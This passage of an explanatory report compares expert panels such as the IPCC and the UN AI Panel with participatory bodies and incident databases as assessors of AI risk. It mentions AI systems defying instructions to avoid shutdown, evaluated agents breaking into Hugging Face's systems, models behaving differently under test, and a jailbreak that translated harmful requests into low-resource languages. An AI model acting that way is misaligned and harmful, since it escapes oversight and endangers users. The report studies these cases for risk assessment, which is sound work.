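# Expert panels and participatory bodies as assessors of AI risk

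## What a technical assessment of AI risk has to do

A technical assessment of AI risk is a published judgement, drawn from existing evidence, of what AI systems can do, what harm they may cause and how sure anyone can be about either. Governments want such assessments because most lack the staff to examine the most capable models themselves, and the companies that build those models hold much of the data.

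Two international assessments now exist. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, followed in February 2026. The other assessment is the *Preliminary Report* that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), or UN AI Panel, published in July 2026. The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The usual model for such assessments is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists have summarised climate research for governments since 1990.

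All of these are expert panels, in which appointed specialists draft and publish under fixed procedures. In a participatory body, people who were not appointed as experts contribute evidence, judgements or priorities. Whether such a body could take over some of the panels' work, and do it faster, depends on what that work involves.

### Research, testing and advice

Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) define an assessment in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* as a formal effort to gather selected knowledge and make it public in a form that decision makers can use. They call an effort formal if an outsider can easily tell who took part, what they produced and who issued it. Advice that a minister gets in private is not an assessment in this sense because it is not published.

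A researcher adds a finding to the literature, while an assessor judges what the literature as a whole supports. Clark and colleagues allow an assessment to include new research, but the UN AI Panel's mandate is to synthesise what others have found.

Model testing is easy to confuse with assessment. A tester runs a particular model on particular tasks and records a score. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to the UN AI Panel. An assessor then has to work out what can be inferred from that score about the model outside the test. The Panel gives several reasons for caution. A model may have memorised the answers during training, or it may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own products, and government experts mostly see the results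 that the companies choose to share. People also use models with tools and other software, so the Panel wants evaluators to examine the whole deployed system.

Policy advice goes further and tells a government what to do. The Panel describes its role as policy-relevant but not "policy-prescriptive". A committee of the US National Academies sorted assessments of global environmental change into four types (process, impact, response and integrated). Process assessments describe what is happening and why, and are not meant to offer policy options. In practice, an assessment can easily move towards advice. The UN AI Panel's July report calls a UN-based platform for dialogue with AI developers "one promising option" and suggests that the Global Fund on AI that the UN Secretary-General had proposed may help poorer countries. These remarks go beyond describing evidence, although they are not instructions.

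### The evidence dilemma

Governments have a particular reason to want this work done quickly. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* used the phrase "evidence dilemma" for the position of policymakers who must weigh an imminent advance without much evidence about it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The UN AI Panel adopted the term and said that by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to make the decision.

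A new capability or harm is assessed only after two delays. Researchers first need time to study it, and assessors then need time to read the studies, agree on what they mean and publish. A faster panel shortens only the second delay. Shortening the first requires gathering evidence sooner. The Panel's suggestions include collecting incident reports and user-reported outcomes after a system's release, work that many scattered contributors could plausibly share.

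In July 2026, the Panel's main example of AI systems violating safety instructions to avoid shutdown came from laboratories. That same summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel published a brief on the breach on 21 September, announcing it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. If the Panel had kept to its annual cycle, governments would have waited for the report that is to inform the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. But Oweke notes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that these briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

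Even an instant assessment would not fully resolve the dilemma. A government cannot decide from the evidence alone how much evidence to demand before it acts, because that depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Credible, relevant and legitimate

Accurate and timely assessments can still go unread. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) examines water management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting in the Pacific and southern Africa, international crop research, and fisheries in the North Atlantic. It concludes that information influences decisions when its audience sees it as all three of credible, relevant and legitimate. Information is credible if the audience believes the evidence and reasoning are technically sound. It is relevant (the paper's word is "salient") if it bears on a choice the audience faces and arrives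 in time for it. It is legitimate if the people affected believe the process was fair and took account of their concerns.

All three are perceptions, so one document can be credible to a ministry but worthless to the farmers the ministry regulates. An assessment needs enough of each, because plenty of one does not make up for too little of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment had scientific weight, but the governments it was written for had little interest in its questions and largely ignored it. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries objected that the process included too few of their scientists and perspectives.

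Assessments are hard to design because improving one attribute can weaken another. If officials help to frame the questions, the answers become more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics shaped the science. Excluding officials protects credibility but risks producing a report that nobody needs. Widening the membership to make the process fairer can raise the same suspicion, or can shift the subject away from what a particular audience wanted to know.

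This trade-off is not inevitable, however. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state water managers chose the questions that a computer model of the local aquifer should answer. Federal and university scientists built the model and kept their own peer review, while technicians from the water district supplied readings from local wells. Participation made the model more credible, partly because it now contained local data. It probably also mattered that the farmers had a say in the questions but not in the hydrology.

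*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash et al., 2003) claims that efforts to link science to action are more likely to work when they raise all three attributes together. *Volcano alert level systems*, a later paper on hazard warnings, reports that this claim is based on more than 30 case studies. But case studies are better for explaining particular successes than for showing how often an approach fails. Clark and colleagues describe their follow-up as exploring propositions rather than testing hypotheses, and they treat the three attributes as necessary but not sufficient. One of their contributors, Stacy VanDeveer, found that acid-rain assessments gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe largely because of changes in the politics around them rather than in the assessments themselves.

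The evidence on AI is even more limited. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) drew on an expert workshop and describes much the same tensions. Including more countries makes an assessment more politically acceptable but slower. Relying on peer-reviewed work makes it more rigorous but excludes the newest data, which companies hold. The paper concludes that no single institution could meet every demand. This conclusion is an informed judgement, as nobody had yet run the institutions that would test it.

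### Four yardsticks

Legitimacy, accuracy, speed and resistance to capture are the most important measures for comparing a UN panel with an open website or a room of randomly chosen citizens.

Surveys can measure legitimacy, in the sense that Cash and colleagues gave the term. Researchers would ask officials and members of the public in many countries whether they accept the process as fair, both before and after the conclusions appear, because people easily overlook flaws in a process when they like its results. The most informative figure is how many of those who dislike the conclusions still accept the process. Attendance is a cruder measure, but it shows who is missing. The UN AI Panel cites a UN count in which 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance.

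Accuracy differs from credibility because people can trust a false claim or distrust a true one. As Cash and colleagues point out, people who cannot check a claim often judge it by who took part or which organisation stands behind it. Independent reviewers can measure accuracy by checking a random sample of factual statements and counting the errors. Forecasts allow a stricter test, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) over many forecasts. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not, so lower is better.

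Speed is the time between a study or incident becoming public and the assessment reflecting it. How often a body publishes is a poor measure of speed, because a yearly report may rest on evidence that was already old when drafting closed. Speed is only part of what Cash and colleagues mean by relevance, since a quick assessment is still useless if it answers a question nobody asked.

Capture, the steering of an assessment by an interested party, is the hardest to measure because whoever succeeds at it has reason to hide it. Exposure to interested parties can be counted. Oweke observes, for example, that four of the UN AI Panel's forty members hold their main jobs at large US technology firms. This shows an opportunity for influence but doesn't show whether anyone has used it. A better test would be to remove the people, money and evidence that come from any one company or government and see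 how much the conclusions change. For an open platform, researchers could estimate how many false accounts it would take to shift a result by a given amount.

### Three meanings of "participatory"

The word "participatory" covers three arrangements that need not occur together. Open contribution means that anyone may submit evidence, text or a judgement without being appointed. Representative selection means that organisers choose members, usually by lot, so that the group mirrors a larger population. Decentralised decision-making means that no single group controls the final result.

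Four familiar bodies, including forecasting platforms and citizens' assemblies, combine these in different ways. On a forecasting platform, people put probabilities on future events, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. A citizens' assembly brings together members of the public, chosen by lot, to hear evidence and then deliberate.

| Body | Who may contribute | Whom the participants represent | Who settles the result |
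|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Appointed authors; outside experts may comment on drafts | Delegates represent their governments | Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line |
| Wikipedia | Almost anyone | Nobody but themselves | Volunteer editors, page by page |
| Forecasting platform | Anyone who registers | Nobody but themselves | A formula combines the forecasts; staff write and resolve the questions |
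| Citizens' assembly | Members chosen by lot; invited experts give evidence | The wider population | Members vote on a question that the organisers set |

Openness and representativeness tend to conflict. The people with time to edit an encyclopedia or make forecasts are not a cross-section of the public, and a citizens' assembly has to turn volunteers away to protect its sample. Decision-making is also less often decentralised than it appears. A forecasting platform may take in thousands of opinions, but whoever words the question and chooses the formula for combining them has considerable power over the answer. Wikipedia comes closest to full decentralisation, but its editors don't claim to represent the public. So an argument that participation makes an assessment legitimate might hold for an assembly chosen by lottery but not for a website that anyone can edit.

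### Four kinds of question

A participatory body may be able to answer some kinds of questions an assessor faces but not others. The UN AI Panel's work includes examples of four kinds.

Some questions concern present facts, such as how many people use AI. According to the UN AI Panel, more than a billion people use conversational AI every week. Assessors can count users and check each other's counts, but only as far as they have access to the records, many of which companies hold.

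Questions about causal mechanisms are harder, because the same facts fit several explanations. The Panel cites a study that found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and contrasts it with Danish data showing almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. It takes the difference as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers in exposed occupations, so the gap may partly reflect who was studied. Elsewhere in the report, the Panel concedes that current research does not allow a clear conclusion about the labour market. Resolving such questions requires people who can evaluate research designs, whether or not they have been appointed to a panel.

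The Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Forecasts based on that range differ widely. If a system can manage one-hour tasks now, then in two years it could manage 64-hour tasks at the faster rate and about 11-hour tasks at the slower one, supposing that either rate holds. Forecasts are the easiest judgements to score, because events will show whether they were right, but they are also the easiest to confuse with findings. The Panel's September brief separated what the Hugging Face breach showed from where such behaviour might lead, and did not predict a severe loss of control.

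Finally, assessors have to decide which risks matter most, which is a value judgement. The Panel's July report covers "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, a selection that data alone could not settle. People who accept the same facts can still disagree about such choices. Pouget and colleagues record that when the first international report on advanced AI appeared in interim form in 2024, Ireland's representative objected that its tone was too negative. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, asked why the UN AI Panel had picked the Hugging Face breach for its first brief, and why its members treated it mainly as a failure of the model rather than of corporate oversight. The Panel's press release does call neglected basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson, so the disagreement is more about emphasis than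 omission. Better data about the breach could narrow it, but part of the disagreement is about who should answer for what the agents did, and the Panel's forty scientists have no special authority to decide that.

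## How expert panels select authors, draft, review and approve

Readers who cannot check a panel's findings have to trust its members and the procedure its drafts went through. The IPCC's procedure is long. The panel adopted the current rules in 1999, and governments amended them seven times between 2003 and 2013. The two international assessments of AI have kept some of the IPCC's steps and dropped others.

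### How the IPCC writes a report

Under the IPCC's rules (2013), work on a report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. The Bureau, a committee of scientists elected by the member governments, picks the participants, mostly from people nominated by governments and observer organisations. The member governments then decide whether to commission the report, and agree on its outline, schedule and budget. This makes the report more likely to answer questions that governments have, but it also lets them exclude subjects. *Governmental Approval*, a study of the governments' part in the process, notes that governments have at times objected to terms such as "fossil fuel", in some cases because oil producers preferred to keep the main causes of warming out of view. The outline still leaves authors considerable freedom, and governments do not comment on the text until the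 second draft.

The Bureau also selects the authors. For the seventh assessment, now under way, the IPCC appointed 664 experts in August 2025 from 3,771 nominees, after checking them for conflicts of interest. Governments and observer organisations nominate candidates, and the Bureau may add people it knows from their publications. The Bureau has to balance scientific viewpoints, regions, men and women, and newcomers and veterans. A writing team should normally include at least two people from developing countries. Experts from developing countries and economies in transition make up 51% of the 664, up from 44% of the 721 in the previous round, which partly answers the early complaint that the IPCC neglected them. Turnover is high, and according to the IPCC's *Authors* page for the physical-science volume of the sixth assessment, 63% of its authors were new to the process and so had to learn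 the rules as they went.

Chapter authors start from the published literature and give priority to peer-reviewed work. They may use reports from governments, companies and research institutes if they check the quality themselves. Newspapers are generally not acceptable sources, and blogs and social media never are. Lead authors must record scientifically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. These standards suit a field with many journal articles, but AI companies announce many of their findings in blog posts. A panel that followed the same rules strictly would therefore miss some of the newest evidence.

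Review is the most open part of the process. The IPCC (2024) encourages every interested expert to comment on the first draft, and for the fifth assessment people could register as reviewers by declaring their expertise. Governments also review the second draft, and later send a further round of written comments on the summary for policymakers, the short document that accompanies each volume. The sixth assessment, finished in 2023, drew 206,478 comments. About 61,500 were on first drafts and about 131,000 on second drafts (counting the single round on the synthesis report). Governments sent the remaining 14,000 or so on the final versions.

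IPCC authors have to answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and answers once the report is out. On the physical-science volume, this meant nearly 75,000 comments for 198 coordinating and lead authors, or about 380 each. When the IPCC (2023) surveyed those authors, many asked for a modern online tool to replace the spreadsheets they had been merging by hand, sometimes answering the same comment twice.

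Reviewers cannot change the text themselves, so a correct comment helps only if the authors act on it. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who make sure the authors consider every substantive comment, but the lead authors remain responsible for the wording. In the terms set out earlier, the IPCC accepts open contributions without decentralising the decision.

IPCC authors attach a degree of certainty to their main findings. The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* explains that this certainty reflects both the available evidence and how far the literature agrees. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high". Where authors can put a probability on an outcome, they use words with fixed meanings: "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. These fixed meanings keep ministers and scientists from reading the same word differently, but the ranges are too wide for precise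 scoring. If a "likely" event doesn't happen, the forecast's Brier score could be anywhere from 0.44 to 1, depending on the probability the authors had in mind.

### Line-by-line approval

Governments approve only the summary of an IPCC report line by line. They accept the full chapters without debating the wording, and the IPCC states this on the cover. Delegates and scientists go through the summary in an approval session until they reach consensus, which takes about a week and often continues through the night, according to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* The summary has to remain consistent with the chapters, so a government can soften or delete a sentence more easily than it can reverse one.

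The IPCC (2024) describes endorsement as a dialogue between the people who will use a report and those who wrote it, and says it underpins the report's authority. A government that has agreed to every sentence will find it awkward to dispute the findings later.

Its effect on the text is easier to measure. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared the drafts that governments received with the final versions of eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments. All eight grew, by between 17% and 53%. Authors made 598 of the 886 changes to the fifth assessment's summary on climate impacts before the approval session began, mainly to improve clarity, rigour and explanation. The 288 changes made during the session had more to do with policy relevance, extra examples, emphasis and balance. Written comments,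 which don't require a meeting, therefore seem to bring most of the improvement in clarity and rigour. Christopher Field, a co-author of the study, had co-chaired the working group behind the climate impacts summary, so the study's judgement of each change's purpose was not independent.

Material was cut where the politics were most sensitive. The fifth assessment's summary on cutting emissions lost three figures and ten panels that sorted countries' emissions by region or income group, and its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. But opposition did not always succeed. *Changing climate change*, a study of the IPCC's work on the carbon budget, describes how China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil resisted references to cumulative emissions in 2013. The carbon budget links people's total carbon dioxide emissions to the resulting warming, and was reportedly the last part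 of the physical-science summary to win approval. The chapter's authors had expected opposition, partly because of the review comments, and had prepared their text for it. According to Mach and colleagues, the passage on cumulative emissions almost doubled in length from the draft.

National influence may also work through the authors. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, studied government comments on the sixth assessment's summary on cutting emissions. Comments were more likely to succeed when the section's authors worked in the commenting government's country. Crippa and Bayer doubt that governments applied direct pressure, because authors who were government officials showed no such favouritism. They suggest instead that academics gain from good relations with the government that funds research and hands out appointments.

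That explanation is still uncertain. Crippa and Bayer also asked 225 IPCC authors to judge comments from governments whose nationality varied at random, and the nationality made no difference. They attribute this to the artificial setting, since real authors decide in teams and can justify a decision by pointing to the underlying report. They may be right, but scientists and officials in the same country may also read the same research and agree on its merits.

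### The glacier error and the 2010 review

In 2007, the IPCC's volume on climate impacts grossly exaggerated the loss of Himalayan glaciers, stating that they were likely to disappear by 2035. The chapter cited a report by the campaign group WWF rather than a peer-reviewed study. After the error became public, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures. According to the Deccan Herald (2010), the Council traced the error to a failure to examine the existing literature and to take account of experts' review comments. The people who controlled the text had not heeded useful warnings from open review.

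Twelve experts led by Harold Shapiro, a Princeton economist, produced the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010). They interviewed participants, heard from critics and posted a questionnaire open to the public. According to Princeton University's *Assessment Report on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)* (2010), they concluded that the IPCC's process had succeeded overall but needed stronger management and more transparency. The committee wanted the IPCC to explain how it chose its participants and what kinds of information it would accept. It also asked the working groups to describe uncertainty more consistently and, according to PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010), wanted more room for alternative views. The committee did not re-examine the climate science, but the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency had separately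 re-examined some of it and concluded that the IPCC's errors did not affect its key findings.

Science News' *Academies recommend that IPCC make changes* reported that the review had also found the IPCC's procedures inadequate for identifying errors reliably or responding quickly to events. In 2011 the IPCC adopted a formal protocol for corrections. Anyone may report an error to the secretariat. The leaders of the relevant working group decide whether to take it up and, if so, consult the chapter's original authors. If the authors agree, they draft a correction. If they do not, a small review group examines the claim, and a committee of at least three outsiders may then examine it too. The IPCC has up to two months to appoint each body, which then has two months to report, so a disputed claim can easily take eight months.

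The protocol covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. It does not allow revisions based on newer research. This stops critics from reopening every judgement, but it also means that statements that have gone out of date stay in place until the next report. For an assessment of AI, outdated statements would probably be a bigger problem than factual slips.

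### Does consensus understate risk?

The glacier claim overstated a danger, but other critics of the IPCC think consensus usually understates danger. If everyone has to accept a sentence, a group may settle for its weakest version or leave out a danger it cannot quantify. Shapiro acknowledged in his preface to the 2010 review that the controversy had spread to the dangers of "group think", but his committee examined only procedures.

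Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues made the fullest case for such a bias in *Climate change prediction* (2013). They argued that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because they value restraint and fear looking alarmist. One of their main examples is the IPCC's 2007 projections of sea-level rise by the end of this century. The upper figure, 59 centimetres, excluded any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because the literature offered no basis for estimating it. The IPCC disclosed the omission, but a planner who took 59 centimetres as the worst case would have been misled.

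Measurements allow a partial test of whether consensus makes estimates too low. In *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011* (2012), Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave found that the sea had risen by about 3.2 millimetres a year since 1993, 60% faster than the IPCC's best estimate of 2 millimetres. They also found that global temperature had closely followed the IPCC's projections, which suggests that consensus does not make every estimate too low.

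Government approval does not consistently tone down bad news. In the fifth assessment's summary on impacts, the passage on global economic damage more than doubled in length between the draft and the final version. This is weak evidence, because the added words may be qualifications rather than warnings.

These cases support a narrower criticism than the critics' general one. A panel is most likely to understate a risk when it cannot yet model part of the risk and publishes a number that omits that part. It can correct for this without giving up consensus by stating, next to the number, what is missing and whether including it would raise or lower the result.

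The UN AI Panel did something similar in July 2026 when it listed seven areas in which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. One was the use of AI by terrorists or other private actors to make biological weapons. The Panel wrote that AI is steadily lowering the expertise this requires, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. Nobody can yet say whether the Panel's judgements understate or overstate the risks of AI, because there is no equivalent of two decades of sea-level readings to compare them with.

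### The International AI Safety Report

The chair of the *International AI Safety Report* makes the final decisions about it. The UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the rules for the first report and gave its chair, Yoshua Bengio, final authority over the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. He appointed a writing group and a set of senior advisers. A secretariat handled the administration and could advise him on whom to appoint.

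Countries took part through an Expert Advisory Panel. Those present at the Bletchley summit nominated 31 representatives, and the United Nations nominated one. The panel had to meet at least twice during the preparation of each report and give feedback on drafts, but its members could not veto any of the text. The chair was supposed to seek consensus among them and made the decision himself if they could not agree. Members who still disagreed after seeing a near-final version could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

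This arrangement is much quicker than a plenary, and it lets readers see dissent. An IPCC delegate who objects to a sentence can hold out until the wording changes, and readers of the final summary may never learn of the objection. Under the British rules, the sentence stays as it is and the objection appears beside it. But much depends on the chair. A chair with strong views could choose writers who share them, and the advisory panel could then only record its disagreement. The rules offer some protection by requiring a breadth of expert views and disclosure of contributors' interests.

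The rules also allow some sources that haven't been peer-reviewed, because the field moves too fast, and require only that sources be of high quality. This lets the writers use newer evidence than the IPCC's rules would. But they then have to do some of the checking that a journal would have done, without thousands of outside reviewers to help them.

### The UN AI Panel

An open call for members of the UN AI Panel in the autumn of 2025 attracted over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of the applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. The selection took account of expertise, discipline, region and gender, as well as nominations from member states. The Panel has 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two members of any one nationality.

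Once the Panel's members are appointed, governments have no formal say over the text. The Panel has no equivalent of the IPCC's approval session, and its findings need no approval from the UN. Its members have promised not to take instructions from any government. The General Assembly left much of the working procedure to the Panel, which elected its own co-chairs and may form working groups and consult outside experts informally.

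The Panel's members first met on 3 March 2026 and published their report on 1 July. They wrote it in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and over 60 virtual meetings. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and answered to the Panel on matters of substance. The Panel mentions no outside review before publication in its account of how it worked. It presents the report as a foundation for later, wider consultation with external experts.

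The reference list shows signs of haste. Several works appear twice among its 386 entries, including the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and a study of chatbots that flatter their users. These duplicates are harmless, but outside reviewers would probably have caught them and might also have caught any more serious errors.

The duplicated reference also shows that the two AI assessments are closely connected. The UN AI Panel draws on the *International AI Safety Report*, and Bengio has led both. A government should not treat agreement between them as independent confirmation.

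The Panel says that its report represents a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. Its members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, presumably meaning "unanimous". *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, used the same phrase in an almost identical disclaimer, which referred to a "majority consensus".

A formula like this allows 40 people with different backgrounds to publish quickly, since no one member can block the text. But readers cannot tell whether two members or fifteen disagreed, or about what. A government would care much more if members doubted the report's statement that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking than if they doubted its figures on internet access. The Panel could have asked its members to vote on each main finding and published the totals, which would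 have added little time to the three months.

### What the shorter procedures leave out

| | IPCC | *International AI Safety Report* (rules for the first report) | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The Bureau chooses authors, mostly from nominations by governments and observer organisations | The chair chooses the writers; countries nominate the advisory panel | The General Assembly appoints members from the Secretary-General's list |
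| Who reviews | Any expert who registers, and governments | The advisory panel and senior advisers | The members; they may consult outsiders informally |
| Who approves | Governments, by consensus | The chair | The members, by "broad consensus" |
| How disagreement is shown | Authors describe valid minority views in the text | Footnotes or an appendix, if advisory panel members ask | The text reports conflicting studies; a general disclaimer covers disagreement among members |

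Both AI assessments omit government approval, and neither has anything on the scale of the IPCC's open expert review. A panel could keep one of these steps without the other. Approval mainly gives governments a stake in the result, while review brings in knowledge that the authors lack and is the step most likely to expose a mistake like the glacier claim, if the authors heed the reviewers.

Review is also the easier of the two to fit into a short timetable. The IPCC normally allows eight weeks for a round of expert comments and never less than six without special permission. Two such rounds would have used up the UN AI Panel's entire three months. A single six-week round would have taken about half that time, and perhaps less if members had released chapters as they finished them. Someone would still have had to read and answer the comments, and the panel's 40 members also have other jobs.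 Even a twentieth as many comments as the IPCC's physical-science volume received would have meant almost 100 for each member.

Panels can also reach agreement quickly by choosing an easier subject. The Singapore Consensus came from a meeting in April 2025 where more than 100 participants from universities, companies and governments discussed priorities for AI safety research. They grouped the priorities under assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of systems after release. People who disagree about how likely a disaster is can still agree that a problem deserves study, so they can endorse a list like this much more easily than an assessment of the risks. Governments can use the list to decide which research to fund, but they need a different kind of document to judge how serious the risks are.

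## How open contributors collect and check evidence

The IPCC's outside reviewers comment on its authors' drafts. Outsiders can also contribute evidence that the authors would never have found. A panel mostly reads studies and company documents, but many people use AI in places and languages that developers hardly test.

In 2020, Stanford researchers tested speech recognition systems from five large companies and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the five had warned investors about unequal performance, either before the study or in their next filings. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to at least one translation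 of 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% of the requests in English. Other failures are local, such as when Google's earthquake alerts for Android phones reportedly underestimated the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people.

Nobody had to appoint the people who noticed these things, but someone still has to check what they report.

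### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database, which grew out of a spreadsheet in 2018, takes submissions from anyone. Most are news articles. According to *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), an editor first asks whether the article describes a specific event that caused harm or nearly did, and whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If the event passes, the editor looks for an existing record of it and, if there is one, adds the article as another report. Otherwise, the editor creates a new numbered incident with a short description.

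The editors check for relevance and duplication. They do not try to establish whether an allegation is true, which is why many of their titles contain the word "reportedly". A panel that cites the database still has to judge the original source.

The database held 6,173 reports in May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* by its director, McGregor (2026). In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) traced 4,932 of 5,866 submissions to just 123 named contributors, or about 40 each. An unknown number of anonymous people sent the rest.

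With so few contributors, one diligent person can change where AI harm appears to occur. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton, an editor at the database, had noticed reports of fake election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as evidence of how often incidents occur. The search was still worthwhile because it preserved cases that the international press had largely ignored.

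The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger monitor, which for now is an automated survey of the press with hardly any human contributors. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. A news service groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events, about 1,000 of which concern AI. A small language model discards the irrelevant ones, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify each article separately, and the monitor uses the most common label. Finally, another model compares the event with the ten most similar entries and merges any that match. The OECD is still developing a way for the public to submit incidents.

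By early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* contained about 19,660 entries. One described a speech about AI risks by the head of the British intelligence service MI6. Two others, both dated 4 December, appear to describe the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as separate events.

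Duplicate entries and general stories about a problem can greatly inflate the monitor's counts. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed both kinds of entry, three individual cases remained. Lawsuits keep such cases in the news for months, so the inflation is probably smaller on average across the monitor.

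Merging duplicates automatically creates its own errors. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 264,776 news reports, mainly in Chinese and English, and grouped them into 54,386 incidents. In an early trial, they let a report join a group if it matched any one member, and a single group ended up with more than 260,000 reports. They then required each report to match every other report in its group. This rule tends to split incidents, and it turned 351 known incidents into 476 groups. If it split incidents at the same rate across the whole dataset, the true total would be closer to 40,000, which is still more than 20 times the size of the AI Incident Database.

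About two-thirds of the reports in RiskNet came from one commercial collection of Chinese news. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that the AI Incident Database relies almost exclusively on English-language media. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that three countries account for 60% of the incidents in AIAAIC, another public collection. A panel that used only the English-language databases would know little about AI incidents in most of the world.

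Gradual harms are missing from incident records in every language. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children and warns that growing dependence on a chatbot, or slow persuasion by one, rarely produces an event for a journalist to report. None of the records contains a child's own account.

### Why incident counts are not rates

The AI Incident Database had just over 750 incidents when its editors wrote *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By the end of July 2026, its numbering had passed 1,600. It doesn't follow that AI had become twice as dangerous, because the number of reports is the product of three quantities:

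reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms that someone reports

Suppose that a chatbot becomes safer while its use grows fourfold:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Harms per 1,000 uses | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total harms | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of harms reported | 1% | 1% |
| Reports | 10 | 20 |

Reports have doubled, although each use is half as risky. Someone who sees only the last row cannot rule out that use stayed the same and the chatbot became twice as dangerous, or that journalists covered twice as large a share of the same number of harms.

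The share of incidents that become public changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public interest in AI brings more incidents to light, but that individual failures may get less coverage as the technology becomes routine. Analysts therefore cannot correct the incident counts by multiplying them by a fixed number.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the true rate of the self-harm cases. Matching incidents in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The researchers combined figures on chatbot use with OpenAI's data on how often users raise the subject and how often its models respond badly. They estimated that American users had 4 million conversations about self-harm in 2024, of which 2.4 million went badly, and 12 million in 2025, of which 4 million went badly. The estimated risk per conversation therefore fell from about 60% to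 33%, even as the number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds.

Those totals are probably too high, because OpenAI measured bad responses in deliberately challenging conversations, and the paper applies the results to all conversations about self-harm, including those with other companies' chatbots. The downward trend is more believable than the levels, but still uncertain. When the researchers simulated the errors in their estimates, 59% of the runs showed growing exposure with falling risk per conversation, while 32% gave no clear classification.

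According to a presentation on the OECD's incident monitor at AAAI (2026), an AI conference, incidents were increasing in number but stable as a proportion of all AI-related news events. That proportion depends on what journalists cover, so a year full of product launches would lower it even if the products had become more dangerous.

Counts are still useful as a minimum for the harm that has occurred, provided the records are genuine and distinct. A single well-documented case can also prove that a kind of failure is possible, which may be enough reason for a panel to ask for better data.

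### Public red-teaming

Red-teamers try to make a system misbehave. The organisers of a public red-teaming event can record failed attempts as well as successful ones, so they can calculate how often attempts succeed. Incident databases lack the total needed to calculate such a rate.
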